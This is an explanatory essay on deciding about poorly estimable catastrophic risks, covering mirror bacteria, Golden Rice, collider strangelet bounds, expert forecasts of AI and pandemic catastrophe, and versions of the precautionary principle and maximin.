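Governments can still act before anyone has made a mirror bacterium. The molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and natural organisms mostly use one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognize germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect it, and the viruses and predators that limit natural bacteria might not be able to attack it.

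In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that a mirror bacterium could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants across much of the world. They published a 299-page technical report with the article and concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not real. Several of the scientists were giving up their own goal, including recipients of a $3 million National Science Foundation grant in 2019 to build mirror cells, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. One recipient, the biochemist Kate Adamala, said in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that she could list the remaining steps and that none of them depends on a breakthrough that might never come.

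Their change of mind is better evidence than a warning from outsiders, since they knew the work well and stood to lose money and prestige. They could still be wrong, because no one has observed how an immune system responds to a mirror bacterium, and many of the predictions extrapolate from experiments on single molecules.

According to *Microbial Primer*, high-security laboratories greatly reduce the chance of an escape, but accidents and deliberate removal still happen, and neither containment nor countermeasures can yet reduce the risk to an acceptable level. One escape might be enough, because the bacteria would multiply.

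Most official responses to mirror life so far are recommendations. Britain's chief scientific adviser chaired an expert meeting in January 2025, and Germany's biological safety commission endorsed the scientists' advice that September, according to *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards*. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders as a first step toward laws. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisers called for a global forum to agree on "red lines". A UNESCO committee wants a worldwide moratorium.

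The United States has gone furthest in restricting the creation of mirror organisms. Its July 2026 policy classifies this work as dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal money cannot pay for it. The policy does not prohibit purely computational work, including the design of new organisms, unless it involves a foreign institution on a government list. The organizers of a September 2026 conference in Singapore write in *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* (The Straits Times) that no binding worldwide ban exists and that many of the restrictions do not cover privately funded work.

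Scientists have not settled how far short of a finished mirror bacterium the limit on research should lie. Mirror-image molecules are useful in medicine because the body breaks them down slowly. More than 20 approved medicines contain at least one mirror-image amino acid, and etelcalcetide, which treats dialysis patients, consists almost entirely of them. The techniques that produce such molecules would also help someone build a mirror cell. A limit on only the last step would restrict little useful research, but it leaves little time to stop a laboratory that has completed all the others. The Singapore organizers favor closer scrutiny as research gets nearer to something that can copy itself.

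In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (RAND Corporation, 2026) doubt that governments can rely on adjusting the rules as they learn. They expect few reliable warning signs, and control could become impossible with the first successful experiment. They want the United States to promise never to make mirror life, even if it suspects another country of trying, and to work with China from the start. By their argument, one of the usual reasons for regulated development doesn't apply to mirror life, because slow and careful progress would teach people little about the danger before it arrived.

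The scientists' condition for lifting the restriction may therefore be hard to meet. Officials at the British meeting recorded that people would not understand many of the risks unless mirror life were created. Researchers can safely study how immune cells respond to single mirror molecules, because the molecules cannot reproduce. A strong response would be reassuring, but a weak one would leave the ban in place. In practice the policy is close to relinquishment. This seems acceptable because most of the known medical benefits come from mirror molecules, which the ban does not cover.

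### Golden Rice

Opponents of mirror life object to one kind of organism, while opponents of Golden Rice mostly objected to genetically modified crops as a whole. Golden Rice is genetically modified to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills young children in places where families eat little besides rice.

The inventors of golden rice described the first version in 2000. Regulators in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have since found the rice safe to eat, and nobody has shown that it harms people or the environment. But Greenpeace and other groups campaigned against it, partly because they expected it to clear the way for other genetically modified crops. In 2013, protesters tore up a field trial in the Philippines. The country approved commercial planting in 2021, but a court there revoked the permit in April 2024,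 citing scientific uncertainty about the rice's safety.

Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition*, estimate that the delay in approving the rice lost India about 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade, counting both early deaths and disabilities such as blindness. Their model treats approval as irreversible, which gives a government a reason to wait for more information. For waiting to make sense in this model, India's government must have acted as if approval carried costs of at least $199 million a year, such as from environmental damage or a fight with campaigners.

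This figure depends on assuming that the rice was ready in the early 2000s and that farmers would have grown it and families eaten it. The first version contained too little beta-carotene to help much. Breeders had a version with far more by 2005, but in 2014 the International Rice Research Institute reported that the plants in its trials yielded less than ordinary local varieties. If a good variety could not have reached farmers before 2010, opponents were responsible for much less than the whole loss. Ingo Potrykus, a co-inventor of the rice, has replied that the rules slowed the breeding by making every outdoor trial difficult and expensive.

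Even a tenth of the estimated loss would be 140,000 years of healthy life, which is a lot to lose to avoid a danger that nobody had good reason to expect. Test results were unlikely to settle the objections to the rice, unlike the concerns about recombinant DNA in 1974. Several regulators examined and approved the rice, but the campaign against it continued.

### What can a record without disasters show?

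When a strictly regulated technology causes no disaster, it is hard to tell whether the rules prevented one or the technology was safe anyway. Suppose people believe there is a 10% chance that a new kind of research is dangerous, meaning that it has a 50% chance of causing a disaster within twenty years if unregulated and a 5% chance under strict rules. Twenty years without a disaster under strict rules should lower the 10% only to about 9.5%, because a disaster was unlikely even if the research was dangerous. Another twenty years without one after the rules are lifted would lower it to 5%. A good record is much stronger evidence of safety when precautions are weak, so recombinant DNA's record under the relaxed guidelines is more informative than its record under the strict ones.

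Even a long period without a disaster rules out only fairly large risks. Fifty years without one would be unlikely if the yearly chance were 6%, but unsurprising if it were 1%, and a 1% yearly chance of a global catastrophe would be intolerable.

These cases are also famous, and people retell them because they suit an argument. Advocates of caution cite Asilomar, where scientists restrained themselves and nothing went wrong. Their critics cite Golden Rice and the German reactors. A random sample of technologies would include many dull cases in which modest rules had modest effects, and surveys of abandoned technologies come closer to such a sample. No sample can include a global catastrophe that regulators failed to prevent, because none has happened yet.

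The harm that regulation causes is easier to observe than the harm it prevents, which distorts any comparison of the two. Economists can count the people who died in cold Japanese homes, because thousands faced that risk, but they cannot count the people who would have died in a pandemic that did not start. A government that considered only measured effects would therefore conclude that nearly every precaution against a rare catastrophe had failed, even those that had prevented one.

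Scientists all obeyed a voluntary pause on some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, when the field was small, and NIH loosened its guidelines within a few years as evidence suggested the risks were lower than feared. Later halts ended less reliably. Japanese reactors stayed off for years after the Fukushima emergency, and American virologists have waited for a review board that the government was slow to create. A limit does the least harm when it covers something with few uses and researchers can run a test whose result could end the limit. Mirror life meets the first condition but perhaps not the second. Regulators have to estimate how likely a mirror bacterium would be to spread, with no past examples to draw on.

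## Can anyone know how small the probability is?

A weather service can check its forecasts of a 10% chance of rain by counting how often rain follows them. Nobody can check estimates this way for a mirror bacterium that spreads around the world or an AI that kills everyone, because neither has happened. Some critics conclude that probabilities for such events are too unreliable to guide policy.

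### The objection

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic by pointing to similar past cases, a reliable theory, or a good record of earlier forecasts. They think none of these works for human extinction from AI.

Insurers estimate a driver's chance of a crash from the records of similar drivers, and choosing a different comparison group might change the answer by 20%. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as comparisons. None of these shows whether anyone can build a superintelligence or keep control of it.

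Theory can make up for a lack of past cases in a purely physical system. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. No comparable theory connects progress in AI to the chance of losing control of it.

A good forecasting record is also little help, because it hardly shows whether someone exaggerates tiny risks. Suppose two forecasters know the exact probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. But if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the two forecasts differ for only one event in a hundred, and by at most one percentage point. Showing with 95% confidence which forecaster is better would take about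 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to study its risks or take up forecasting. They think a government should justify restrictions on people's freedom with reasons those people could accept, and that an unexplained number is not such a reason. They would therefore reject limits on AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

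Data on smaller harms are not enough to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, notes that a trend fitted to the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that estimate would apply only to the AI that exists now. This objection is weaker for particle colliders, because physicists have a well-tested theory and similar collisions have occurred in nature for billions of years.

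### What the Moon shows about colliders

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a physicist trying to calm fears about black holes seems to have started a new one about strangelets. These are hypothetical particles that contain a third kind of quark in addition to the two in ordinary nuclei. A negatively charged strangelet that came to rest might attract a nucleus, absorb it, and keep growing until it had converted the whole Earth.

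In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues list four conditions for this disaster. Strange matter must be stable in bulk, small lumps of it must last long enough to do harm, its most stable form must have a negative charge, and a collision must be able to make it. They thought each condition unlikely and considered the theoretical arguments sufficient, but they also looked for evidence in nature. Cosmic rays, which include fast-moving nuclei, have been hitting the Moon for about five billion years without turning it into strange matter.

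In that time, about 10²⁸ iron nuclei have hit iron in the lunar soil at energies at least as high as an older accelerator's. Most strangelets produced would move so fast that they broke up before they stopped, so the physicists divided the number of collisions by a million. That leaves the equivalent of 10²² trials without a disaster, which puts the chance per collision below about 1 in 10²². RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so its total risk is below 2 × 10¹¹ / 10²², or 1 in 50 billion.

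The bound is weaker if we count only collisions more like RHIC's. The last column of the table multiplies each bound by 6 billion, the number of people alive at the time.

| Lunar collisions that count | Equivalent trials | Bound on the risk over ten years | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, lower energy | 10²² | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Gold on iron, lower energy | 10¹⁷ | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
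| Iron on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Gold on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹¹ | None | Up to 6 billion |

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, pointed out a gap in the lunar argument. On the Moon, a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, so anything the collision produces keeps moving and probably breaks apart. RHIC's two beams collide head-on and might leave a strangelet almost at rest. They therefore considered the rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Any slow strangelets produced there would collect in the gas that forms stars, and those stars would later explode. Since a typical galaxy has no more than about five supernovae per thousand years, they calculated that RHIC's risk over ten years was below 1 in 50 million.

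This argument also has a gap, because a strangelet that lasted a millionth of a second would decay long before it reached a star but could still come to rest at RHIC and start growing. The Moon's survival is evidence against such strangelets unless collisions make them only at rest. A dangerous strangelet would therefore have to be both short-lived and made only at rest to escape both arguments. Jaffe and colleagues found this highly contrived, but they conceded that observations alone could not completely rule out a disaster.

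### How many deaths can a tiny risk hide?

A 1-in-50-million chance of killing 6 billion people is an expected 120 deaths. Adrian Kent argues in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2002) that no government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 members of the public, so the 1-in-50-million bound alone should not have reassured anyone. De Rújula told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. But people who dislike risk should consider the gamble at least as bad as 120 certain deaths.

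Dar and colleagues also wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. At their bound, the yearly risk is 1 in 500 million, so running the collider for that long could carry a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. According to Kent, the first version of the Brookhaven review described a bound of 1 in 5,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The reviewers removed such remarks after he criticized them. Kent understood that the US government had already approved the experiments based on the first version.

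The 120 deaths are an upper limit on the expected number, not a forecast. The physicists had shown that the risk was no higher than 1 in 50 million, and it is zero if current theory is right. Kent argues that a bound is enough by itself only if people would go ahead knowing that the risk was exactly that high. Otherwise they also have to rely on theory.

Kent based his estimate of an acceptable risk on British rules for nuclear waste, which aim to keep the yearly chance of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million. For a global catastrophe that would kill 6 billion people, the same number of expected deaths implies a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Counting everyone who might live in the next billion years lowers the limit to 10⁻²². Some people at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a far looser test, under which a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk of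 extinction from an asteroid, roughly 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent replies that the far larger number of deaths from natural causes would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 people a year.

Kent's limits leave out the benefits of the experiment, as he partly concedes. The American judge Richard Posner argued in *Catastrophe* (2004) that governments should use cost-benefit analysis for such risks. At $10 million a life, the expected cost of running RHIC is at most $600 billion if the bound is 1 in 100,000, $1.2 billion if it is 1 in 50 million, and $1.2 million if it is 1 in 50 billion. If the discoveries were worth $1 billion, the collider would clearly pass the test only with the bound of 1 in 50 billion. The result therefore depends on a judgment about which collisions in space resemble those in the machine.

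### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

A physicist who calculates a one-in-a-billion risk has assumed that the calculation is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to drop that assumption. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen either with a sound argument or with a flawed one, so its total probability is

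P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A safety report supplies only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose this is 10⁻⁹, the argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The risk is about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. If the reported risk were 10%, the same chance of a flaw would hardly change it.

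The chance that an argument is flawed may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them got the scrutiny that top journals get. Hospitals make errors in 1% to 2% of drug doses, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. Physicists can also leave something important out of a model. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected the reactions of one form of lithium. Dar and colleagues' argument has about 30 steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

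Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the RHIC safety argument after the machine had been running for five years. If collisions like RHIC's often destroyed planets, observers would exist only on the planets that survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. When they corrected for this, they got a bound of less than 1 in a trillion a year, which was lower than the original one and still supported the conclusion that RHIC was safe.

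The hardest number to estimate is therefore P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. As Jaffe and colleagues stress, a mistake about how often cosmic rays collide does not make strangelets any more likely to exist. If this chance is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the corrected risk in the example is only 2 × 10⁻⁹, about twice the reported figure. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to use, and they put the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead. For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's larger machine, even accepting up to 1,000 expected deaths and assuming a 1-in-10,000 chance of a flaw would require P(X | not A) to be below 0.15%.

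Allowing for the chance that a safety argument is wrong can raise the estimated risk enormously without making any practical difference. Michelangelo Mangano, one of the LHC's safety reviewers, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the argument is wrong, and a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster if it is, the risk is 10⁻¹⁸. That is at least 10²² times Mangano's figure, but the expected number of deaths is still less than one hundred-millionth.

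A second, independent argument reduces the risk of relying on a flawed one. The LHC's reviewers argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate almost immediately. They added that any that didn't evaporate would probably keep their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have made ones that stopped inside the Earth. They also argued that even stable, neutral black holes either would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If three arguments each had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of failing, all three would fail one time in a billion. But arguments that rely on the same theory can fail together, as Kent warns about RHIC.

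Critics reply that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues answer that without a plausible way for the pencil to end the world, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and that safety reports should be taken at face value, the risk in the example is about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the reported figure.

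### What forecasters think

Researchers cannot estimate the risk from AI or an engineered plague by examining something like the Moon, so they have asked people for their judgment. In the 2022 tournament that supplied several of the probabilities for AI, nuclear war and pandemics, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts, explaining their reasons and debating them in teams. Because nobody could score the answers until 2100, the organizers, the Forecasting Research Institute, paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for predicting what other participants would say.

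The median expert gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe would kill over a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the median estimates were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The two groups disagreed enough about engineered pandemics to affect whether Clancy would advise a philanthropist to speed up science.

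The debate hardly narrowed these gaps. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on distant questions, where no result would soon show they were wrong. The people most worried about AI gave especially extreme long-range forecasts, but not extreme short-range ones. A later project asked 22 people who disagreed about AI to work together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics put it at 0.12%.

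The experts were not a random sample. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The wording of a question can also change the answers. In a survey highlighted in a discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who were more used to thinking about probabilities.

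The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that this would happen by then, and experts 8.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, expecting machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as those machines did.

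Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than simply predicting that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. The institute also found no clear relation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The superforecasters' larger errors on AI progress give some reason to doubt their low estimates of AI risk, but someone who misjudges how fast AI will improve can still be right about how dangerous it will be.

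In newer forecasts, the probability depends on the speed of AI progress. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked another panel for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity. These are the median expert answers from its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress until 2030 | Rapid AI progress until 2030 |
|---|---|---|
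| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the report of the panel's first results, experts on average gave the slow scenario a 28% chance and the rapid one 23%. If the risk in the remaining cases is between 2% and 10%, the overall chance by 2100 is about 4% to 8%. The AI experts in 2022 put it at 12%, but they were different people answering a different question, so the lower figure doesn't show that opinion has changed.

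The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance of this by 2050 at 62%. Researchers will be able to check some forecasts about events of this size within a few years, though accuracy on these may be little evidence of accuracy about extinction.

### Which decisions survive a thousandfold error?

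People who decline to estimate a risk still have to decide what to do about it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the engineers who warned about the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to rely on either. NASA still had to launch the shuttle or delay it. Because doing nothing is also a choice, people have to work with rough probabilities.

A decision can also imply a probability that nobody has stated. If the world's people would pay $80 billion to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, allowing a risky experiment worth $80 million makes sense only if its risk is below one in a billion. A government that allows it without making an estimate is acting as if the risk were that low.

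Narayanan and Kapoor face the same problem. They write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is also a judgment about an unprecedented event. A reader of their essay replied that uncertainty also means the risk could be high, and that policies should help in that case too. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a probability given without reasons deserves little trust. Published probabilities at least let others see who was wrong, as *A case for nuanced risk assessment* emphasizes, but only after the period a forecast covers has ended.

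Some decisions stay the same even if the estimate is a thousand times too high. In the table, the loss avoided is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of 8 billion lives at $10 million each. The collider's risk is the bound from Dar and colleagues, and the AI pause is assumed to remove a tenth of the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate. The other risks and all the costs are invented for illustration.

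| Precaution | Cost | Risk removed | Expected loss avoided | Loss avoided if the risk is 1,000 times smaller | Still worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety review of an experiment | $1 million | 1 in a million | $80 billion | $80 million | Yes |
| Never making a mirror bacterium | $1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | $80 trillion | $80 billion | Yes |
| Giving up a collider | $1 billion | 1 in 50 million | $1.6 billion | $1.6 million | No |
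| A one-year worldwide AI pause | $2 trillion | 0.038% | $30 trillion | $30 billion | No |

Even at $1 million a life, the first two precautions would be worthwhile if the probability estimate were wrong by a factor of a thousand. Cheap precautions and bans on things with few uses therefore don't require a precise estimate. Expensive precautions do, and in Jones's model of AI safety spending, even a tenfold error can change the result from a large budget to none.

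Estimates can also be too low. An experiment worth $1 billion with a reported risk of one in a billion looks worthwhile, because the expected loss is $80 million. If a flaw in the safety argument makes the real risk one in a million, the expected loss is $80 billion. Errors in the small figures for colliders are therefore dangerous mainly when they make people too confident. The large figures for AI, such as 3%, could be wrong by a factor of a thousand only by being too high, since no probability exceeds 100%.

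When such an error would change a decision, improving the estimate may be more useful than arguing about the policy. Kent wants society to agree on an acceptable risk before anyone proposes a particular experiment, and experts with no stake in the experiment to lead the debate well in advance. Ord and colleagues suggest having one team assess the risk and another look for mistakes in its argument. Both proposals would have cost very little compared with building RHIC.

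## Does the precautionary principle settle the question?

Many treaties and laws apply the *precautionary principle* to risks that nobody can estimate well. The principle is a family of rules that call for protective action before anyone has proved harm. West Germany based its environmental policy on a forerunner of the principle in the 1970s, and the European Union later wrote the principle into its treaty. Some versions are compatible with regulated development, while others would allow only a ban.

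### Weak, strong and catastrophe-only versions

Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, start from the work of the philosopher Neil Manson, who found the same three parts in every version of the principle. The damage condition describes the harm. The knowledge condition sets how strong the evidence must be that an activity could cause that harm. The remedy is what people should do if both conditions are met.

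Governments adopted the table's weak version in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Scientists, lawyers and environmentalists wrote the strong version at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reprints both. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) proposed the version that applies only to catastrophes.

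| Version | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (Rio) | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | A threat, without full scientific certainty | Don't use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Strong (Wingspread) | Any harm to health or the environment | A threat, even if cause and effect are unclear | Take precautions, and make the activity's supporters prove it safe |
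| Catastrophe-only (Taleb and colleagues) | Severe worldwide harm, such as extinction | A suspected risk, without near-certainty of safety | Don't go ahead |

The weak version requires very little. Turner and Hartzell point out that a company could take no precautions and still comply, as long as it didn't give scientific uncertainty as its excuse. The strong version requires much more, because it shifts the burden of proof. Some scholars want to shift it for AI too, according to *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of policy reports by American states. The states' reports hardly discussed slowing or refusing AI.

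But the strong version is vague about what counts as a threat. If the slightest suspicion is enough, almost every activity qualifies as a threat. If regulators need solid evidence first, the principle no longer covers the uncertain cases it was meant for. Turner and Hartzell doubt that anyone can make the principle precise without making it implausible.

### A rule against every option

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raises a more basic objection in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He argues that the strong version "leads in no direction at all", because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk.

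Suppose a region can build a nuclear reactor or keep burning coal to produce 8 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. The strong version forbids the reactor because it might melt down. It also forbids coal, which would kill about 200 people a year at 25 deaths per terawatt-hour. Having neither would mean blackouts in hospitals and cold homes, so the strong version forbids that too. Comparing the risks favors the reactor, which would cause about 15 expected deaths a year even if it had a 1-in-3,900 yearly chance of a meltdown that killed 60,000 people.

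The Wingspread statement puts the burden of proof on people who propose an activity, and a supporter could reply that this excludes those who leave things alone. But burning coal is an activity too, and exempting whatever people already do would protect the status quo however deadly it was. The statement also asks decision-makers to examine all the alternatives, which is sensible, but they would still have to weigh one risk against another.

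Sunstein thinks the strong version of the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they like equal gains, they tend to think nature is benign, and they miss the side effects of regulation.

The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, quoted in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026), offer a better defense of precaution. They imagine a regulator choosing between an option with well-understood consequences and one that depends on "unknown unknowns". If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis that includes only known risks will make the unfamiliar option look better than it is.

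*Criticising Taleb’s Precautionary Principle Paper* (2019), a post on the blog Conjectures and Refutations, quotes the physicist David Deutsch calling the principle "blind pessimism". It takes his objection to be that the principle assumes innovations will make the world worse. The long rise in incomes and lifespans supports Deutsch's view of technology as a whole. But it is weaker evidence about a mirror microbe, because an unexpected benefit would add fairly little, while an unexpected harm could be irreversible.

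### Sunstein's two narrower principles

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) defends some forms of precaution, with one principle for irreversible harm and another for catastrophic harm.

Under the irreversible harm principle, when regulators know neither how large nor how likely an irreversible harm is, they should give up something now to keep the option of preventing it later, much as an investor pays for the right to buy a share at a fixed price. For example, they could require that a new organism stay in sealed laboratories while researchers study it.

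The word "irreversible" needs care, because time only runs forward and every loss is in some sense permanent. Sunstein's *Irreversibility* (2010) distinguishes losing flexibility from losing something unique. Human extinction would be a loss of both kinds. Both options in a decision may also cause irreversible harm. For example, a country that gives up nuclear reactors and burns coal instead emits carbon dioxide that will stay in the air for centuries.

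The catastrophic harm principle calls for special precautions against the worst outcomes. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, gives three reasons for it. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. And sometimes nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. A careful cost-benefit analysis could correct the first two problems, so only the lack of probabilities is a reason to use a different rule for making decisions.

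*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) reproduces an example in which Sunstein compares a certain loss of 200 lives with a one-in-a-million chance of losing 200 million. The expected number of deaths is the same, but he would deal with the second danger first, because he thinks losing two-thirds of Americans would be more than a million times as bad as losing 200. Most people seem to have the opposite preference. In 13 of the 19 survey results the paper lists, people preferred a gamble that might kill many at once to a less risky option with the same expected deaths. Sunstein regards this as neglect of unlikely disasters, though some people may want a chance of losing nobody. Most of the surveys involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, so they are weak evidence about how people view extinction.

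Sunstein also warns that removing the worst case can do more harm than leaving it. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. Jeremy Waldron, reviewing a book by Sunstein in the London Review of Books (2008), applies this doctrine to Iraq. The United States invaded to remove the chance that Saddam Hussein had such weapons, and tens or hundreds of thousands of Iraqis died. Waldron also criticizes Sunstein for giving too little attention to who bears the burden of a precaution and who suffers without it.

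### Choosing the least bad worst case

When nobody can assign probabilities, one possible rule is *maximin*, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with a choice between two offers. The first gets you either $100 or a bullet, and the second either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely the bullet is, you should take the second offer.

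Following the rule can also lead to bad decisions. Each row of the table shows what a society gains or loses by allowing or banning a technology. The figures in the first row come from *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024), and those in the other rows are invented.

| Situation | Allow: best / worst case | Ban: best / worst case | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gain, small loss | +$2 billion / −$10 million | 0 / 0 | Ban |
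| Small gain, huge loss | +$10 million / −$2 trillion | 0 / 0 | Ban |
| Small gain, huge loss, and a ban drives the work into secret laboratories | +$10 million / −$2 trillion | 0 / −$4 trillion | Allow |

In the first row, maximin gives up a possible $2 billion to avoid a loss that a large country would hardly notice. Gardiner therefore limits the rule to cases that meet four conditions, three of which he takes from the philosopher John Rawls:

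- Nobody has reliable probabilities.
- People care little about what they could gain beyond the safe option.
- The other options could end in a way that people cannot accept.
- The threat is realistic.

The second row could meet all four. If it does, the case for maximin is strong, but critics call it trivial because people should obviously avoid a disaster when they give up almost nothing to do so. Sunstein thinks real disputes seldom look like this. Removing the worst case for AI would mean losing very large gains in health, safety and money, and removing it for pandemics might require everyone to stay at home indefinitely.

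The problem is worse when there are many dangers. Sunstein imagines a society facing up to 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other hazards that are very bad but not catastrophic, and up to 90% likely. Under maximin, the society might spend everything it has on preventing one of the catastrophes and have nothing left for these other hazards.

Maximin also ignores best cases. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls a small or unknown chance of an enormous benefit a "miracle" and suggests it may be the mirror image of a worst case. The *minimax regret* rule does count lost benefits. It compares each choice with what would have been best in hindsight and picks the one whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. In the first row, the most a society could regret is $2 billion if it bans the technology and $10 million if it allows it, so under this rule it should allow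 the technology. The rule also gives a sensible answer in the other two rows. But because it uses no probabilities, it would require someone who valued AI's best case above the survival of humanity to go ahead even if disaster were nearly certain.

Some economists object that only a person with an infinite fear of risk would use maximin. Sunstein replies that this assumes people know the probabilities, and maximin is meant for cases where they don't. He gives more weight to the objection that such cases are rare. Regulators can often say that a risk lies between, say, 1% and 5%. Sometimes even a wide range is enough to justify a rule. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, it is worth adopting whatever the probabilities are.

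A range of estimates does not always settle the matter. In the joint project on AI risk, the skeptics' and the worried group's estimates differed by a factor of more than a hundred, so an expensive precaution could be well worth taking under the higher estimate but wasteful under the lower one. Sunstein thinks no simple rule works in the hardest cases. If the danger is truly catastrophic and waiting to learn more would be unwise, he favors strong protective measures and accepts that society may end up taking too many.

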